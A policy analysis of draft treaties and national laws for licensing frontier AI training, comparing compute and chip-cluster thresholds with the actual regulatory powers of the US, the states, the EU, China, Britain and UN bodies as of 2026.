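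Another option is to stop relying on FLOP. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper, warns that definitions based on FLOP may not last, because new designs make training more efficient. It lists other measures that a law could use, including benchmark scores, revenue, and the number of users or parameters. Revenue and user numbers are easy to check, but they are only known after the model is released, which is too late for a licence to train. PauseAI's comparison with GPT-4 needs no revision, because developers with more efficient algorithms will expect more capability from the same run. But PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. The compute-cap treaty keeps FLOP for the common rule and lets states add their own criteria, such as benchmark performance. That seems the most workable compromise, although a state that does not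 want to restrain its companies would add none.

### Why the drafts limit chips as well

A FLOP limit is only useful if someone can tell when a developer has crossed it. Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the MIRI drafts require monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold in 7.3 days and the 10^24 threshold in two years.

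These times are realistic, but faster ones are possible. The H100's rated speed is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training in which the chips do useful work half the time, which gives the same times. A developer who kept the chips fully busy could halve both times, though hardly anyone does.

The two numbers are meant to fit together. Someone with an unmonitored cluster can reach the size at which a run needs approval, but would need two years to reach the size at which runs are banned. The smallest run takes only five weeks, so a developer could probably carry it out unnoticed. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

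Under the cluster rule, two standard servers with eight H100s each are legal, but adding a third in the same building is not. Machines in different places count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task. Someone who ignored the rule could still buy ten sets of 16 chips, each legal on its own, for about $5 million at 2025 prices and spread them over ten sites. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if the slow links between sites caused no delay, but with today's methods those links would make the run much longer.

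In other drafts, a run at the largest site allowed without a licence would take between 12 days (Trager and colleagues) and just over three years (ControlAI) to reach the size at which the run itself needs one. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster just below the size at which its chips need regular permission could reach the registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under four months, but would need 32 years to reach the size at which runs are banned.

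All of these times shrink when a treaty lowers its FLOP limit. At 1.1 × 10^23, the 16 chips would reach the limit in 81 days instead of two years. To bring that back to two years, the members would also have to cut the cluster limit ninefold, to fewer than two H100s, or less than $60,000 worth of chips. The Director-General's emergency power covers cluster size for this reason, and MIRI's notes mention a limit of eight as a possible next step. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already used eight as its example of a clearly safe number.

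But small clusters are much harder to find, and Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible, and think it would be wrong even if it were.

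## Do the licensing authorities that the drafts assume exist?

Most of the licensing authorities that the drafts assume do not exist. As of December 2026, no government that hosts a leading AI developer requires permission before a frontier training run starts. China vets chatbots and similar services before the public can use them, and the European Commission can order a model off the European market. The US government can ask to see a model before release, and a few American states can demand documents. No international body has any of these powers.

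### The United States

The US government came close to making review compulsory in May 2026. According to The Next Web, a draft executive order would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He signed a much narrower order on 2 June.

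The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars officials from reading this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

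The American order and MIRI's treaty both have a 30-day review period, but under the order the developer can then release the model regardless of what the testers found. A developer may ask during training whether the order will cover its model, but the order doesn't require it to tell anyone that a training run has begun.

The scheme's details are hard to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it.

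The order also changes who does the testing. The American AI safety institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuing shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, towards security against outside threats. The NSA now sets the federal threshold, and NIST is one of several agencies that officials consult.

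Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty would require national institutes to accept each other's test results, but foreign institutes could hardly check a classified benchmark. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

OpenAI's plan would make a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the obligations the plan lists are really steps in a sequence, and that some of them depend on things the plan doesn't mention.

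In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Even then, it would require companies to submit to audits but would not create a licensing authority. The administration's proposal to Congress would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

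### The states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

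A large developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. So if a company has promised not to release a model with certain abilities and releases one anyway, California can fine it. But the company writes the framework, the state doesn't approve it, and the fine comes after the release.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to the Californian law. The prohibition would not have been a licence anyway, since the developer would have judged the risk and the state could have sued afterwards. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from 1 January 2027 large developers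 must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike the conditional treaty, the law has no provision for halting development if the risk is unacceptable.

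These laws may not last. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress in June 2026 that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and noted that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A state licensing office would presumably face similar opposition, and it would probably be stronger.

### The European Union, China and Britain

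The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over general-purpose models than any American law does. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the recitals, developers should know before training ends, because they reserve computing power well in advance. The Commission may therefore learn of a training run while it is under way, whereas the US government has no assurance of learning that early.

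Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask for access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

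None of this amounts to a licence, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The act also largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. If an American company trained a dangerous model in Texas and kept it out of Europe, the Commission could do little. Foreign regulators face the same limit under Aguirre's plan. The act does not cover systems built only for military use.

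China comes closest to requiring a licence before release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion. Officials call this filing, but a company can't lawfully launch such a service unless the administration accepts the filing. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 302 services. The measures set no compute threshold, so a company would have to file before offering the Chinese public a chatbot from any of the three training runs compared earlier, including the smallest two, which fall below the Californian and European thresholds.

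The assessment mostly concerns a model's outputs. Under the national standard, developers prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of those it ought not to answer. Political content is high on the list of risks. A model could pass and still be able to help with a biological weapon, although safeguards against political requests may also help against weapons requests. A governance framework that Chinese standards officials published in September 2025 covers loss of control and weapons misuse, but it is only guidance.

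The measures also exempt research and development not offered to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size for its own use without filing. This is a serious gap for the treaty drafts, because the systems that most worry MIRI and ControlAI could do damage while still inside the laboratory. Still, China has officials with experience reviewing applications for AI models and sending them back, which no Western government has.

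Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-known institute of its kind, but its powers are among the weakest. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and cannot legally require them to hand over a model or stop its release. ControlAI's bill would change that, but ministers oppose it.

| Government | Before training | Before release | After release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
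| US federal | Nothing required | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No power specific to frontier models |
| California | Nothing required | Published framework and report on the model | Incident reports; fines |
| New York, from 2027 | Registration of the company | Published framework | Incident reports; fines |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Nothing required | Published framework | Incident reports; yearly audits from 2028 |
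| EU | Notice that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Documents and, if the Commission wants, evaluation | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
| China | Nothing required | Security assessment and accepted filing for public services | Suspension of the service |
| Britain | Nothing required | Voluntary testing | No power specific to frontier models |

### What developers and their staff asked for in 2026

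Some companies now want more regulation than their governments do. In June 2026, Anthropic called in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* for governments to have the power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Axios noted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

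By the end of November the company's chief executive had extended the idea to training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a commentary by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, explains how they would work. Companies would assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants a defined procedure for this to keep officials from acting arbitrarily or in secret.

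To control the pace of frontier development, Amodei proposes that a qualified agency stop models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures. In September he also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Nearly all the treaty drafts chose compute because it can be counted in advance. Amodei's agency would have to judge a training run from the previous model or from checkpoints, and would be wrong more often than an agency that counted compute.

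Parekh calls the combination something close to a license to train. It is close, but under Amodei's outline a run may apparently go ahead unless the agency objects, so runs would proceed if the agency were too slow or understaffed to object in time.

The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun with an experimental 14-day wait for its own models, and that it says it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. These steps are voluntary, and Anthropic could drop them at any time.

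On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay supporting shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards proved effective. According to Parekh, the essay describes no role for government and no means of enforcement.

Staff at the companies had taken a different position in July, when their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an "international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies among the signatories.

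Neither proposal gives an international body a role in approvals. The letter calls for tools that a treaty would need, but doesn't propose a treaty body to use them. Amodei would give the blocking power to a government. His September plan included coordination with China alongside continued export controls, but he rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He seems unlikely to let a Chinese inspector approve an Anthropic training run. According to Parekh, he intends the five principles for other countries' laws too, so the result would be national licensing in several countries with nobody checking the regulators, like *A Narrow Path* without its commission or joint laboratory.

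The Institute for Progress proposes that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures, as a way to keep the option of cooperation open. The AI Futures Project's Plan A starts with an international deal, but the group now thinks it may be good to begin with domestic rules.

### "Regulatory capture"

AIAIAI.FYI reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, when he blamed its "fear-mongering" for state laws he thought were hurting start-ups. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he suggested a safety researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated".

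By this Sacks mainly means that the leading companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, rather than that regulators go easy on the industry. His argument has some merit. Embedded evaluators and outside audits cost a large company relatively little, and companies that help design the tests may design them around their own methods. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, so it has investors to please.

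The speed limit fits the charge less well. Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier, so the company in the lead waits while those behind it catch up. A company looking for protection from competitors would not normally ask for that. Capability thresholds would also not apply to most start-ups until they had trained something close to the best models.

People who want stricter rules have a better case against Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discussed a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than no bill. A month later Amodei wrote that federal law should be primarily a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Congress may test this position in 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, but a bill would still need the signature of the president who cancelled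 the compulsory review in May.

### The international tier

The United Nations has two new AI bodies, both advisory. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise the evidence on risks and opportunities once a year. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cannot cover military AI. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a company, set a threshold or assess a national regulator.

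The United States opposed even this panel. When the assembly voted on its members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

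The international network of AI safety institutes has the expertise a licensing agency would need, but it can't order a company to do anything, and several of its members have no such power at home either. China is still not a member.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, saying that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has presented the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and share technology with developing countries. Those functions do not include approving or refusing training runs, and China has not offered to submit its own laboratories to it. The organisation might help smaller states as a forum, and it would also let China help write common standards without first accepting inspections.

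Relations between the United States and China are a little better than the UN vote suggests. In his essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Yet The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had turned down wider cooperation on safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The hotline resembles the secure channels in the early stages of MIRI's plan, but it doesn't include the plan's advance warning of large training runs.

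### Which assumptions hold

Of the licensing authorities that the drafts assume, those for chips come closest to existing. The United States already requires licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands restricts exports of chip-making machines. Officials in both countries can refuse a sale before it happens, so a working licensing system exists. But it was built to hold China back, and most of the drafts need China as a member. It also doesn't track what companies do with the chips they already own, information the November agreement would need.

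Some laws also include compute thresholds, but these are far above the level of MIRI's ban, and crossing them triggers paperwork. Several countries have public institutes with skilled testers. ControlAI's brief would turn these institutes into regulators, which in Britain would mainly require an act of Parliament. That is a large political step, but a government could take it without other countries.

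Most of the drafts license training and assume that national regulators can refuse a training run, but no regulator has that power. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would therefore have no countries to certify yet, even if states founded it next year. A treaty that licensed releases could build on existing powers, because China can refuse the release of a public service and the EU can remove a model from its market.

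International approval is even further off. No government has offered to create an agency with the necessary powers, and the United States, which has the most computing capacity, objects in principle. The November agreement avoids the UN, which might make it easier for Washington to accept, but it would still require the American government to let Chinese officials block American training runs. The government has refused to give its own officials that power.

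The exclusive joint laboratory is probably the furthest from existing. Its members would need to ban the largest training runs at home, and none of them has a law written for that purpose. They would then need to agree on a site, a budget and a director. Nobody has started on any of this, whereas the rival-inspector model already has a phone line.
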